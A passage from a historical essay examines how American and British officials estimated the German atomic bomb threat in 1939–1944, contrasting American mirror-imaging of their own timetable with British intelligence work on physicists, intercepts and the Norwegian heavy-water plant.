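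Reiche repeated the message there to a group that included Eugene Wigner, Wolfgang Pauli, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe, and Powers concluded that it had no significant effect on them. Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt almost two years before Reiche arrived, so the message can't have influenced it, although Reiche's son believed it had.

### Why the refugees feared the worst

None of these warnings contained a report that Germany had decided to build a bomb. Even Houtermans said only that the government was serious. The people who received the warnings, including refugees who knew Germany well, inferred the rest from what they knew of the country.

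According to the Nuclear Museum, a quarter of German physicists lost their posts under the law of April 1933, including eleven past or future Nobel laureates. Those who left knew how good the physicists who stayed were because they had studied and worked with them. Peierls, for example, had been Heisenberg's student. They also knew the regime, and some thought a dictatorship would be better than a democracy at forcing research through.

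In the summer of 1939 Heisenberg traveled across the United States, and old friends at several universities urged him to stay. Bethe and Victor Weisskopf tried at Rochester, Wigner offered him a place at Princeton, Columbia repeated an offer from 1937, and Enrico Fermi and Goudsmit tried again in Michigan. He refused them all. Most of these friends concluded that he was a nationalist who would do whatever his country needed in the coming war, and they feared that this would include building a bomb. They had similar worries about Hahn, who had worked on poison gas in the First World War.

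These judgments of character were sensible, and those about Heisenberg's loyalty were probably correct. The refugees were much less able to judge what German officials would fund. Goudsmit wrote that every physicist in the world knew that only Heisenberg could be the brains of a German uranium project, but the army made him only an adviser. Physicists abroad assumed the best physicist would be the most important person in the project, as he might have been if they had been running it.

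The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Physicists in Germany and the United States had gone to their governments about uranium of their own accord. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* notes that Fermi and George Pegram contacted the US Navy a few months before Heisenberg's visit to the United States. By 1940 each country had an official committee and a handful of university laboratories working on reactors, but neither had built one. Germany had the discoverers of fission, the Czech uranium mines and, from the spring of 1940, the Norwegian heavy-water plant. The Allies also assumed that it had captured hundreds or perhaps thousands of tons of uranium ore in Belgium.

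The evidence was good for telling whether a country was doing fission research, but nearly useless for predicting whether it would go on to build a bomb, because the early research is the same either way. A physicist who had thought there was an even chance that Germany would make an all-out effort to build a bomb should still have thought so after hearing from Debye. An even chance that Hitler would get a head start on such a weapon was reason enough to worry.

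### What Washington did

After receiving Einstein's letter, Roosevelt set up the uranium committee under Briggs, the director of the Bureau of Standards. Its first appropriation was $6,000. Groves later estimated that by November 1941, more than two years after the letter, the government had spent about $300,000 on fission research, less than a six-thousandth of what the bomb eventually cost. Smyth describes the work of early 1941 as a set of university projects at Columbia, Princeton and Chicago and in California.

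Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, partly blame this on the country being at peace. Many scientists didn't like to think about weapons of mass destruction. The physicists interested in uranium did not aim their research at war, and the senior people who wrote the reports either didn't learn the essential facts or didn't see their significance.

In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended six months of intensified work on fission. Compton, who signed its report, listed three military uses. Aircraft might scatter radioactive material over enemy territory, though not before 1943. Reactors might drive ships. The third use was bombs, which he did not expect before 1945. He argued that the country "must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage" of being first, but he gave no information about what any enemy was doing.

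Bush wanted something firmer, and in July he received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee, which had built on the work of Frisch and Peierls. The British said that fast neutrons could set off a chain reaction in sufficiently pure uranium-235 and that existing aircraft could carry the bomb. They recommended gaseous diffusion on a massive scale and dismissed the other methods, including plutonium. They thought a bomb could be ready in about two years, which was too optimistic. Compton's guess of 1945, which had spurred nobody to act, was right. Atomic Archive credits the British report with turning the American effort around, because it contained specific plans from scientists whom Bush, the chemist James Conant and the president all trusted.

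The MAUD Committee's finding was about whether anyone could build a bomb. Its report's remarks on Germany mainly reminded the Americans that fission was a German discovery and that much of the Berlin institute was working on uranium, which Debye had more or less told them eighteen months before. But a finding about feasibility also changes the estimate of a rival's chances. The chance of a German bomb is the chance that a bomb is feasible in time, multiplied by the chance that Germany then makes an all-out attempt, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Someone who learned nothing new about Germany, but raised the first figure from 20 to 60 percent after reading the British report, would have to triple their estimate of the chance of a German bomb.

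Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. According to *Bush Reports to Roosevelt*, the president told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without permission. A month later Compton reported that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and that separating it would cost $50 million to $100 million. His range for the uranium was about as wide as the German army's estimate a few months later.

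At a conference on 16 December 1941, the German army decided to give up the uranium project. When Roosevelt returned Compton's report to Bush on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK", nobody in Washington knew of the decision.

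## The peak of American fear, 1942

In the first half of 1942 American physicists learned a great deal about how to make a bomb but almost nothing about what Germany was doing, and they became more afraid of a German bomb than at any other time in the war. Most of the letters that record this come from the files of Bush and Conant, which Hewlett found in 1958, according to PBS's *The Bush Conant Files*.

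### Conant's estimate

By May Conant had to recommend which way of making bomb material the government should pay for. On 23 May he met the heads of the research programs, who guessed, too optimistically, that six bombs could be ready by July 1944, and perhaps by January of that year. They couldn't agree on a method. Conant could back all four candidates (gaseous diffusion, electromagnets, centrifuges and reactors), at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, or choose one and risk ending up with no bomb. According to the historian James Hershberg in *Conant & the Bomb*, the main argument for backing all four was fear of Germany.

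Conant told Bush he thought it very probable that Germany would eventually get the weapon too, since American results now suggested that several methods were likely to work. He also listed signs that the Germans were trying. British intelligence had reported that the Germans had seized a ton of heavy water. There had been reports since 1940 of German scientists working on the problem. The Americans had also recently intercepted instructions to German agents in the United States that showed an interest in atomic weapons.

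The ton of heavy water was probably a large exaggeration. Bush wrote that December that the whole pre-war stock, about 100 pounds, had gone to England, and Heisenberg's group in Leipzig was working with 164 kilograms in the spring of 1942. The reports from 1940 were true but were consistent with either a research project or a bomb program. The intercepts were the only recent evidence about the German government, but a government that merely worried about an American bomb would have given its agents much the same instructions.

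Conant reasoned that if the Germans were "hard at work", they couldn't be far behind, since both sides had begun in 1939 with the same facts, and they might be ahead "by as much as a year, but hardly more". He thought a three-month delay might be fatal, because a dozen bombs on England could open the way to an invasion. But he added that there was much less need for haste if the military thought a dozen or two bombs would only supplement other weapons.

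Conant's estimate was reasonable for a determined German program, but he had little evidence that one existed. Bush copied the passage into a report to Roosevelt, who approved work on all four methods on 17 June and asked only whether Bush had the money.

### The letters of June

| Date, 1942 | Author | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Conant | Germany ahead by a year at most | Both sides started in 1939 |
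| 1 June | Szilard, to Compton | Germany may have a chain reaction | Rumor by way of Switzerland |
| 20 June | Wigner | Material for one or more bombs by summer 1943 | American production plans |
| 22 June | Compton, to Bush | German bombs in 1943 | American schedule, less a year |
| 26 June | Urey, to Bush | German separation plant by summer 1943 | American schedule, less a year |
| 15 July | Compton, to Conant | German reactor running for two or three months | "Apparently reliable information" |
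| 15 December | Bush, to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall | No bomb in 1943, but perhaps six months or a year ahead | American schedule, less the head start |

Szilard wrote to Compton to urge the government to find out how far the Germans had got. Compton agreed, and three weeks later he told Bush that the danger was "even more imminent than we supposed". If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he wrote, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. He didn't see how the Americans could catch up unless the Germans had overlooked something or Allied attacks delayed them. The only defenses he could think of were destroying the German plants or stopping the planes, so he wanted secret agents in Germany to find the plants.

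Wellerstein says that Compton had no intelligence on Germany and was assuming that the Germans were as clever and well informed as the Americans. That is nearly right, though Compton did have Szilard's rumor, whatever its value. He didn't need the rumor to arrive at 1943. The Americans planned to have bombs in 1944, and subtracting a one-year German head start gives 1943.

Wigner had written a memorandum on the likely German timetable two days before Compton's letter. The government still kept it secret seventy years later, so historians know its contents only from what he and others said about it. He apparently assumed that the German schedule matched American plans for separating uranium and making plutonium, and concluded that Germany would have enough material for at least one bomb, and probably several, by the summer of 1943.

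Urey stated his premises more openly than the others, which makes it easier to see where his mirror-imaging failed:

1. An American separation plant will take two more years, so it will be running in the summer of 1944.
2. Germany started a year before the United States.
3. The Germans have worked as efficiently as the Americans.
4. So a German plant will be running in the summer of 1943.

The arithmetic is correct. The one-year head start was a fair guess, because the American committee had done so little before the autumn of 1941. Urey's third premise, about competence, was prudent, since Germany had excellent chemists. But his conclusion also depends on the Germans having put in equal effort, and he didn't argue for that. A plant that takes two years to build and is to run in the summer of 1943 has to be started in the summer of 1941, when nobody in Germany had proposed one.

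The result depends heavily on the assumed German pace. Suppose the job takes three years at the American pace, and that the Germans began in mid-1940 and the Americans in mid-1941, so that the Americans finish in mid-1944. At an equal pace the Germans finish in mid-1943. At three-quarters of the American pace they finish in mid-1944, at the same time as the Americans, and at half the pace they finish in mid-1946. Germany actually spent less than one percent of what the United States did, which is too little to build a plant even slowly.

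Within a week of one another, Wigner, Compton and Urey all gave 1943 as the date for a German bomb. Wigner, like Szilard, worked in Compton's laboratory, and all three men made their estimates by subtracting a German head start from the American schedule. Their agreement reflects this shared assumption and adds very little to the evidence in any one of their letters, though Bush may have taken it as confirmation.

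### How a rumor became reliable information

Szilard heard the news of a German chain reaction from his friend John Marshall in September 1941, nine months before he put it in a letter. He wrote that a son of Dessauer "who arrived from Switzerland" had told Marshall that "according to his information" the Germans had got a chain reaction going. Szilard didn't say where the son got this information. The usual version adds that it came from the son's father and that Marshall was himself in Switzerland, but neither detail is in Szilard's sentence.

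On 15 July Compton wrote to Conant that he had "apparently reliable information" that the Germans had made the chain reaction work, and he guessed that their reactor had been running for two or three months. He didn't name his source. It was most likely Szilard's rumor, but the dates fit badly, since a reactor that was running in September 1941 would have been running for ten months by then. Either Compton had a second report, or he counted from about the time the first one reached him. If it was the same rumor, people had attached a date to it and come to regard it as reliable within six weeks, without learning anything more about Germany.

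Compton knew Szilard and had good reason to trust him, but Szilard was only the last person to pass the information along, and the doubt was about its original source.

The rumor of a German chain reaction in 1941 mattered more than the rest of the evidence because, if true, it would have shown that Germany was ahead. The Americans didn't get their own chain reaction until December 1942, so Germany would have led by at least a year. Heavy water shipments and busy physicists were compatible with almost any German position in the race. Nobody in the United States could check the rumor.

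### Radioactive weapons

The July letter was about a different weapon. Compton thought the Germans might load ordinary bombs with fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms that build up in a running reactor. Such a bomb exploding inside an important factory would make it uninhabitable for some months. He wrote that once the Germans had a reactor of 100,000 kilowatts, it could supply a bomb of about 100,000 curies every day, a curie being roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium. *Fears of a German dirty bomb* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the power as 100 kilowatts, but Compton wrote "hundred thousand". He warned Conant to expect such attacks "within the next few months".

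Even if the rumor had been true, this was much too soon. A first chain reaction produces hardly any heat, while a reactor of 100,000 kilowatts is an industrial plant that needs a river to cool it. Compton had assumed that the Germans were keeping to a schedule that his own laboratory would miss. He expected his experimental plant to make militarily important amounts of radioactive material by the end of 1942, but in mid-December Bush reported that the first American pile had sustained a reaction and that nobody had yet built one that heated itself.

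The idea of the weapon was also American. Compton had signed the May 1941 report that listed radioactive material as the first military use of fission. The alarm in 1942 didn't rest on any report that Germans were considering such a weapon. Wellerstein thinks the fear wasn't crazy, because the weapon might have suited the Germans better than poison gas, but he also thinks people who study radiation intently tend to see every threat as a radioactive one.

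The day after writing to Conant, Compton told one of his physicists to drop his other duties and organize a defense. That autumn the Manhattan District, the army organization that had taken over the bomb project, secretly placed detectors with alarms in its offices in Boston, Chicago, New York, San Francisco and Washington. A few officers at each office learned to use them. Reports of blackened photographic film over a large area would also count as a warning, and scientists in Chicago stood ready to investigate.

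Goudsmit recalled after the war that some of those scientists were sure the Germans would attack Chicago on Christmas Day 1942. They reasoned that the Germans must know Chicago was the center of the American work, and that Hitler loved dramatic gestures. Some of them sent their families to the country. Their reasoning depended on guesses about German knowledge and Hitler's taste, and it left out how the Germans would carry the material across the Atlantic and another 700 miles inland.

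Secrecy about the bomb project made it hard to prepare for this danger, because officials couldn't warn doctors, soldiers or city authorities about radioactive attacks without revealing that the United States was working on atomic energy. They also began to consider using radioactive weapons themselves. A subcommittee that considered the German threat recommended starting studies at once if the military wanted to be able to respond in kind. In May 1943 Oppenheimer wrote to Fermi about poisoning food with radioactive material and advised against any plan that couldn't "kill a half a million men". The Americans then mostly dropped the idea because they were concentrating on the bomb.

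By late 1943 the Americans thought a German radioactive attack on Britain improbable, but they kept preparing for one. Groves arranged for four officers on the American staff in Europe to receive a secret briefing and a manual. In March 1944 he had the matter brought to Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the coming invasion of France. Eisenhower reasoned that his superiors, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, must not expect such an attack because they hadn't mentioned one. Their silence was weak evidence, since few people could discuss the subject. He told only a handful of others, and none of the landing commanders.

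As a cover story, a circular asked medical officers to report cases of a "mild disease of unknown etiology" whose symptoms were those of radiation sickness. Under a plan called Operation Peppermint, teams rehearsed a beach landing with radiation detectors and checked German bomb craters for radioactivity, but found none. The story that some American officers carried Geiger counters on D-Day comes from the memoirs of Compton and Groves. But according to Wellerstein, the detectors were in Britain, ready to move at short notice, and the Allies never put the plan into effect.

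### Looking for the plants

Bush, meanwhile, was trying to locate the German plants by their need for electricity and cooling water. The Board of Economic Warfare gave him information on German power and industry. If he could narrow down the sites, aircraft could photograph and then bomb them. In early July he told General George Strong, chief of Army Intelligence, that the method was "none too promising" but he felt obliged to try it.

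On 21 September he wrote to Strong that it "does not seem to get anywhere". All the power stations the Germans had enlarged were near coal or water power, and they were also importing electricity from Belgium, so a plant could have drawn its power from the existing grid without his detecting it.

The one hint in the other direction was that German officials had complained publicly of an electricity shortage. The complaints, if honest, were mildly reassuring, because a country short of power would have had trouble hiding a plant that used so much of it. Bush presumed that the officials wanted to mislead Germany's enemies. He may have been right, because the new capacity and the Belgian imports did point to an ample supply. But his reading meant that evidence about Germany's electricity supply could raise his estimate and not lower it.

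By the autumn some physicists wanted more drastic measures. Bethe and Weisskopf learned in late October that Heisenberg would lecture in Zurich in December. They first thought of sending someone to sound him out, but any question about a bomb would have revealed that the Americans were building one. So they proposed to kidnap him, with Weisskopf going to Zurich to do it. Oppenheimer and Bush passed the idea to the military, which rejected it, and Weisskopf later called it "harebrained". The planned lecture was itself a small piece of evidence that Heisenberg wasn't running a major bomb program, since a government doesn't usually let the head of its most secret weapons program lecture in a neutral country. Bethe and Weisskopf seem to have seen the lecture only as an opportunity to reach him.

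### Bush's December estimate

By the time of his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Bush had given up the 1943 date. He thought it "highly improbable" that Germany could use a bomb that year but "entirely possible" that Germany was ahead. He also said that there was almost no real information and that comparisons were "nearly pure speculation".

The earliest plausible date for a German bomb moved from 1943 to 1944 because the American schedule had slipped, though nobody had learned anything reassuring about Germany since June. In May the program heads had hoped for bombs in the first half of 1944. In December Bush saw only an extremely small chance of steady production before June 1944, and a good chance only by the first half of 1945. The supposed German lead stayed at up to a year, so the German date moved back with the American one, as one would expect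 if the estimate were made by subtracting a fixed lead from the American timetable.

The heavy water evidence also became more alarming without any change in Germany. Bush knew that the Germans had raised the output of the Norwegian plant and were shipping the heavy water home. It had seemed useful mainly for power, but the Americans had realized that it could also lead to plutonium, an explosive. Bush therefore listed this route as one that the enemy "appears to be following".

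Bush had a more innocent explanation available for Germany's heavy water work. The British had experimented with heavy water more than the Americans, but Bush noted that they had given the work low priority until American scientists found that plutonium would probably explode. A country could therefore work seriously on heavy water without having a bomb in mind, as Britain had done, and German research was in fact closer to this than to a bomb program.

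Bush also had some evidence against German progress, a study that found nothing unusual at the principal uranium mines in German-controlled southeastern Europe. He mentioned it six pages after the estimate, in a passage about ore supplies, and added that there had been a large stock of ore in Belgium. That was a good reason to discount the study, because a German program with the Belgian ore would not have needed to expand the mines. The evidence in 1942 was weak on both sides, and Bush was fairly even-handed in saying so. He still had to put some number in the report, and the only one he had came from the American program.

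### Why the fear peaked when it did

Much of the news about Germany that frightened people in the summer of 1942 had reached the United States by the end of 1941. The new information came from American work on the bomb. Over the winter the Berkeley laboratory of Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, made good progress in separating uranium-235 with magnets. Estimates of the critical mass fell, and the expected power of a bomb rose from 600 tons of TNT to 2,000. In April Compton told the committee in charge that a working reactor was close and that the chemist Glenn Seaborg had found an efficient way to extract plutonium. Goudsmit remembered that many physicists had secretly hoped the bomb would prove too hard to make during the war. Once they saw that it could probably be made in time, the thought of German superiority "drove them almost to panic".

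Their inference was partly sound, since evidence that a bomb was feasible raised Germany's chances too, as the British findings had in 1941. But Lawrence's work with magnets and Seaborg's chemistry gave no evidence of whether the Germans were making an all-out attempt, or of when they had started. Compton and Urey carried their assumptions on both points over from the year before and combined them with a much shorter timetable.

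Wellerstein gives a second reason. He thinks Compton's fears were genuine but also self-serving, since they supported the faster American program he wanted. There is some evidence for this in the fact that Compton and Urey each feared a German version of his own project. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush had put Urey in charge of diffusion, centrifuges and heavy water, and Compton in charge of chain reactions and weapon theory. Urey then predicted a German separation plant, while Compton worried about German plutonium and the waste from German reactors. Ambition could explain this, but so could the fact that people find it easiest to imagine a rival doing the work they know best.

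Conant is a useful check because he had to choose among the methods and had no favorite. He was particularly doubtful about Compton's plutonium project and suspected its backers of caring as much about nuclear power as about a bomb. Yet he too thought the Germans might be up to a year ahead, so the estimate doesn't seem to have depended on wanting money for a particular method. The scientists' interests probably had more effect on how the estimates were worded and on what went unquestioned. That autumn Conant scolded Compton over a vague technical estimate and said that he would hate the record to show that American scientists had lost their critical judgment "under the enthusiasm of the chase". He was talking about the American chances of success, and there is no sign that anyone examined the German chances as critically. Because of secrecy, most of the people who knew enough to do so were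 working on the American bomb.

### Fear and feasibility in the decision to build

Wigner, Compton and Urey wrote the most fearful letters on 20, 22 and 26 June, too late to influence the decision to build, because Roosevelt had approved the large program on 17 June. The letters mainly persuaded Bush that he needed intelligence about Germany. In a more careful passage that did reach Roosevelt in time, Conant argued for speed and for funding four methods at once.

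The Americans seem to have made a serious attempt only because a bomb looked feasible. Einstein's warning had led to $6,000 in funding, and Roosevelt told Bush to hurry only after the British had shown how a bomb could work. But the British findings also suggested that Germany might already be building one, as Hershberg says in an interview for the Nuclear Museum, so even then evidence of feasibility came together with fear of a German bomb.

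German officials also heard that a bomb was possible, but they did not fear that the Americans would have one soon, and they did not go ahead. The comparison is rough, because Germany had less to spare and its scientists asked for very little. Still, it suggests that being told a bomb was feasible wasn't enough to start a crash program. An American government that felt safe from a German bomb might well have picked one method or waited for the pilot plants. The Military Policy Committee was unwilling to do either. In December it planned to start on the full-scale diffusion plant without waiting for a ten-stage test plant due in mid-1943.

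The war was the justification for that haste. Bush wrote that without the highest priority for labor and materials, delays might make it inadvisable to continue the project for wartime use. But he had also begun to give a reason for continuing that didn't involve Germany. Reactors would produce power and probably an explosive, so he argued that the United States must be among the nations that had such plants, even if the war seemed likely to end before anyone had a bomb.

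## Why British intelligence reached a lower estimate, 1940 to 1944

London was a much easier target for a German bomb than any American city, and British scientists had worried about one since 1940. Yet by the end of 1943, as Wellerstein recounts, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. They had no captured reports, but they reached a lower estimate than Bush and Compton mainly because they investigated what particular Germans were doing instead of calculating what Germany could have done.

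The British were at first no less worried than the Americans. In June 1942 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told him that bombs might come into use within two years and that Germany was probably working on them too. According to *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995), which cites F. H. Hinsley's official history of British intelligence, the secret services had by then confirmed only in general terms that the Germans were still active, and the British grew more confident from the spring of 1943.

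### Keeping track of the physicists

Frisch and Peierls had suggested in 1940 that someone should find out where Klaus Clusius was. Peierls later extended the search to German physicists in general, with the help of Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked for him in Birmingham. They listed the people a bomb project would need and looked for them in German journals, where papers normally gave the author's institute. The *Physikalische Zeitschrift* also printed the lecture courses that German universities announced each term. They found most of the physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects.

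If Germany had been running anything like the American project, one would expect many physicists to be missing from German university timetables. By the autumn of 1943, a German reading American timetables could have noticed that Oppenheimer had left Berkeley and Bethe had left Cornell.

Lecture timetables could mislead, because a university could announce a lecture that nobody gave and a physicist could teach while also working for the army. Most members of the uranium club did roughly the latter, so the timetables could not have revealed the research the Germans were actually doing, only a program big enough to empty the physics departments. Evidence about a program of that size was more useful to the British, since a small program would not have produced a bomb during the war.

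A bomb also takes engineers and large firms, which physics timetables don't list, so the British looked for a link between the scientists, the materials and heavy industry. They could account for Heisenberg's movements "all too easily", as Wellerstein puts it, and they saw no attempt to industrialize the work on the necessary scale. They also had some idea where the heavy water went. According to Watson's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), Jomar Brun, a senior man at the Norwegian plant, reported that by the summer of 1942 it was shipping to just two addresses, the physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. Heisenberg's two groups worked in those cities. If the Germans had been building a large reactor, they would probably have sent everything to one new site.

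### What the codebreakers didn't find

Britain was also reading a great deal of German radio traffic. Charles Frank, a physicist who worked for R. V. Jones, the head of British scientific intelligence, spoke almost every day to his office's contact at Bletchley Park, where the codebreakers worked. In *Charles Frank describes keeping track of nuclear work being done in Germany*, an oral history excerpt from the American Institute of Physics, he recalled that virtually nothing explicitly nuclear came through, and that the one or two items that looked as if they might be nuclear generally turned out to be something else.

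Frank argued carefully from this silence. He thought that a project far enough along to be building bombs would probably have had its own cipher if it used radio. Bletchley didn't read every German cipher, but the pattern of traffic on the unread ones gave a rough idea of what they were for. However, the Germans might have banned radio altogether for anything so secret, in which case, he said, "our most reliable source of information would have been unavailable".

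The lack of any sign of a German atomic bomb program in the intercepts is evidence against one, because the same intercepts revealed other large, secret projects. Watson says they gave details of the V-1 flying bomb, the V-2 rocket, new submarines and jet aircraft. Suppose the intercepts had a nine-in-ten chance of catching a bomb program that used radio, and there was a one-in-three chance that the program banned radio. They would then have caught a program about 60 percent of the time, and finding nothing would lower an even chance that one existed to about 29 percent, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

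Jones and Frank remembered their office's part in this differently. In *Most Secret War*, Jones (1978) lists German nuclear work among the fields in which he had "the ultimate responsibility for providing Intelligence". Frank said that nuclear matters were "not explicitly our problem" and that the office only monitored them. Eric Welsh of the Secret Intelligence Service and Michael Perrin of Tube Alloys, the British bomb project, did much of the daily work, so Frank's account is probably closer to how it felt at the time.

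### Paul Rosbaud

The best-known British source was Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked in Berlin for Springer, the publisher of *Die Naturwissenschaften*. His job as a scientific editor gave him good reason to visit physicists and ask what they were working on, and he could understand their answers.

According to Watson, Rosbaud joined an informal gathering of physicists at a Berlin restaurant sometime between 4 and 10 June 1942, shortly after Speer's meeting with Heisenberg. He learned there that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb, because the scientists saw little chance of building one in time for the war. He then flew to Oslo and passed the news to the Norwegian underground.

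The substance is right, and this chain is much shorter than the one behind Szilard's rumor. The details are harder to trust. Watson gives no sources for them, and the Secret Intelligence Service does not open its files on agents, so historians can't compare the story with what Rosbaud sent or find out when anyone in London read it. Rosbaud supposedly reported that the German scientists thought neither the Americans nor the British had the expertise to make a bomb, whereas Heisenberg remembered telling Milch on 4 June that the Americans might have one by the summer of 1944. Either Heisenberg remembered his forecast as better than it was, or Rosbaud was repeating someone else's opinion.

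Njølstad and colleagues attribute the growing British confidence to several Norwegian and German sources, without naming Rosbaud. He may well have been the most important of them, but the case for a low estimate doesn't depend on him.

### German papers on fission, read two ways

At about the same time, Jones noticed that the German journals reaching London through Sweden and Switzerland had begun to print papers on nuclear fission. According to Watson, the papers dated the research to 1940 or 1941 and had been submitted between February and April 1942. Jones inferred that the Germans had kept the work secret while they thought a bomb was possible, had then decided that it wasn't practicable, and were now letting the scientists publish to establish who had found what first.

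The inference was a good one, because the German army had decided to give up the project in December 1941, and German physicists began sending papers to journals about two months later. American physicists, by contrast, had voluntarily stopped publishing on fission in 1940.

Watson reports that many in American intelligence thought the reassuring reports might be part of a German deception. This was plausible, since both sides practised deception during the war. But an analyst who dismisses German publications as deception will presumably also take an absence of publications as a sign of secrecy, so nothing in a German journal could lower the analyst's estimate. Bush had reasoned in much the same way when he considered the German complaints about electricity.

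A better test for deception is how many separate channels the Germans would have had to control. Suppose a reassuring sign is five times as likely if Germany has no bomb program as if it has one. One such sign lowers an even chance of a program to about 17 percent, and two independent signs lower it to about 4 percent. The dates in the journals were independent of Rosbaud, because Jones did not rely on what any German had told a friend. Three more German physicists, Karl Wirtz, Hans Suess and Hans Jensen, visited the Norwegian plant that summer and secretly told the resistance that Germany wasn't working on a bomb. Their statements added less, because Wirtz came from Heisenberg's institute and all three could have been repeating the same talk that Rosbaud had heard in Berlin.

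### What the heavy water proved

The British knew more about the heavy-water plant at Vemork, near Rjukan, Norway, than about anything in Germany. Leif Tronstad, a chemistry professor who had helped design the plant, told them in 1941 that production was rising. He escaped to Britain that autumn and kept in touch with people inside the plant.

Ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of heavy water per ton, so nobody makes heavy water in quantity without a reason. Rising production showed that the Germans were serious about nuclear research, but, as Njølstad and colleagues say, it could not show what kind. The British decided in April or May 1942 to stop the production without knowing whether the heavy water was for a bomb project or something more modest.

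The production figures were also somewhat reassuring. In September 1942 the Americans estimated that the Germans were receiving about 120 kilograms of heavy water a month, according to Groves's memoir, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *120 kilograms of heavy water were being delivered to the Nazis* (2025). At that rate the Germans would have needed more than four years to collect as much as the first American heavy-water reactor used, and they would still have had to run a reactor and extract the plutonium. They could have shortened the wait by building more plants, but those would also have left traces.

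The planners seem never to have seen this arithmetic. Tronstad knew the output, but because of secrecy nobody told him that a reactor could make plutonium. The physicists who knew this did not explain to the planners how many years Heisenberg would need.

### The raids and the damage estimates

The Allies attacked Germany's heavy water supply four times. On 19 November 1942 two bombers left Scotland towing gliders with 34 British soldiers aboard. Both gliders and one of the bombers crashed, and 41 men died, including some whom the Germans killed after capturing them.

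Three months later, on the night of 27 February 1943, nine Norwegians climbed down into the gorge below the plant and up the other side. Some of them got into the cellar and blew up the 18 cells that produced the finished heavy water. They escaped without firing a shot. Joachim Rønneberg, who led them, said he doubted that any group sent into Europe had better intelligence. Tronstad had told him where to find the key to the lavatory, in case he needed to lock up a guard.

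Such knowledge didn't help the British judge how long the damage would last.

| Estimate | Delay to production |
|---|---|
| First British estimate, in Groves's memoir | About 2 years |
| Estimate after the raid, in Desplat (2020), in *Audacious Raids* | 8 to 12 months |
| Revised British estimate, given to General Marshall | About 12 months |
| Actual delay, according to Njølstad and colleagues | 5 months |

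Groves heard that the plant was partly running again in April, while Desplat dates the return of production to August, using the files of the Special Operations Executive, which ran the sabotage. Both can be right if the Germans had rebuilt the cells by April and needed the summer to refill them with concentrated water. The early reports that the equipment was a total loss were true. The mistake was to infer a long delay from the destruction, because the delay depended on how fast the Germans could replace the equipment, and 18 cells in a cellar were not hard to replace.

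The Americans did better here than the British. Groves had "different information" and said so. Field Marshal Sir John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, gave Marshall the twelve-month figure after what Groves called gentle prodding. Groves then got Marshall to propose bombing.

The British had doubts about bombing the heavy-water plant. The deputy chief of the air staff pointed out that the target was small, deep in a valley and in a basement. On 16 November 1943, 173 American bombers attacked. They damaged the factory and the power station and killed 21 Norwegians, but hardly touched the heavy-water cells. The Norwegian radio team near the plant reported it "completely destroyed" and unlikely to produce again during the war. Although the cells had survived, the Germans did stop production, and they decided to ship the heavy water they had to Germany. On 20 February 1944 saboteurs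 sank the ferry carrying it, killing 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers.

After the first successful raid, the Germans repaired the cells quickly, which suggests that they wanted the heavy water. After the bombing they gave up, although the cells had survived. A government that thought it was close to a decisive weapon would probably have kept going or moved production underground. Groves himself later partly attributed the decision to a lack of appreciation "at high government levels" of what the product might be worth.

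### Did London withhold what it knew?

Watson argues that the British government knew for well over a year that there would be no German bomb and "let Washington work on in the dark". In Watson's view, the Americans might not have built their own bomb if Britain had told them.

His dates make this hard to accept. He treats Groves's appointment in September 1942 as the start of the American program, but Roosevelt had approved work on all four methods on 17 June. Rosbaud could hardly have got his news from a Berlin restaurant to Oslo, London and Washington in time to affect that decision. The British also did not behave as though they knew. In July 1942 they gave the highest importance to destroying the Norwegian plant, and in November they lost 41 men trying. A government that is fairly sure may still take such precautions, but they are poor evidence that the British had settled the question.

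A more modest version of the charge holds up better. The British were growing confident in their lower estimate from the spring of 1943 and, according to Wellerstein, passed on their conclusion around the end of the year. Alarming British reports seem to have reached the Americans much sooner. Urey had the "heavy paraffin" story in December 1941, and by May 1942 Conant knew about the seizure of a ton of heavy water. The delay needn't have been deliberate, since a single alarming fact is easier to pass on than a gradual judgment that nothing much is happening.

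American restrictions were also partly to blame. *The British Mission* describes them as so severe that the two countries exchanged little beyond material on gaseous diffusion and heavy water. Churchill complained to Roosevelt early in 1943 with little effect, and relations improved only after Bush and Stimson, the secretary of war, visited London that July. The Manhattan Project opened a liaison office in London in December, according to the Nuclear Museum.

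Watson also says that many American intelligence officers took the reassuring reports for disinformation, which they could hardly have done without hearing of them. He may mean after 1943, or only the journals, which anyone could read. In either case, their disbelief counts against his claim that earlier sharing would have changed American policy. The British conclusion changed little when it arrived. In February 1944 Stimson was still telling congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". Germany was also no longer the only reason for the work. In June 1943 Bush had discussed with Roosevelt how the program's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind as the target.

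### Groves's letter to Dill

On 17 January 1944 Groves wrote to Dill about the British assessment. He agreed that German use of an atomic weapon was "unlikely", and that the "indirect and negative evidence" the British had gathered supported this. But he could not "accept it as a final conclusion" while there were definite possibilities to the contrary. He wrote that someone would first have to explain away the early interest of German scientists and the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material.

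Groves was asking what it was safe to do based on the British reading of the evidence more than he was disputing that reading. His copy of the letter is in a file on radiological defense, and the precautions against a radioactive attack required only a few briefed officers, a manual and some detectors. If failing to prepare could lead to thousands of deaths on a landing beach, the precautions were worth taking even if the odds against an attack were hundreds to one.

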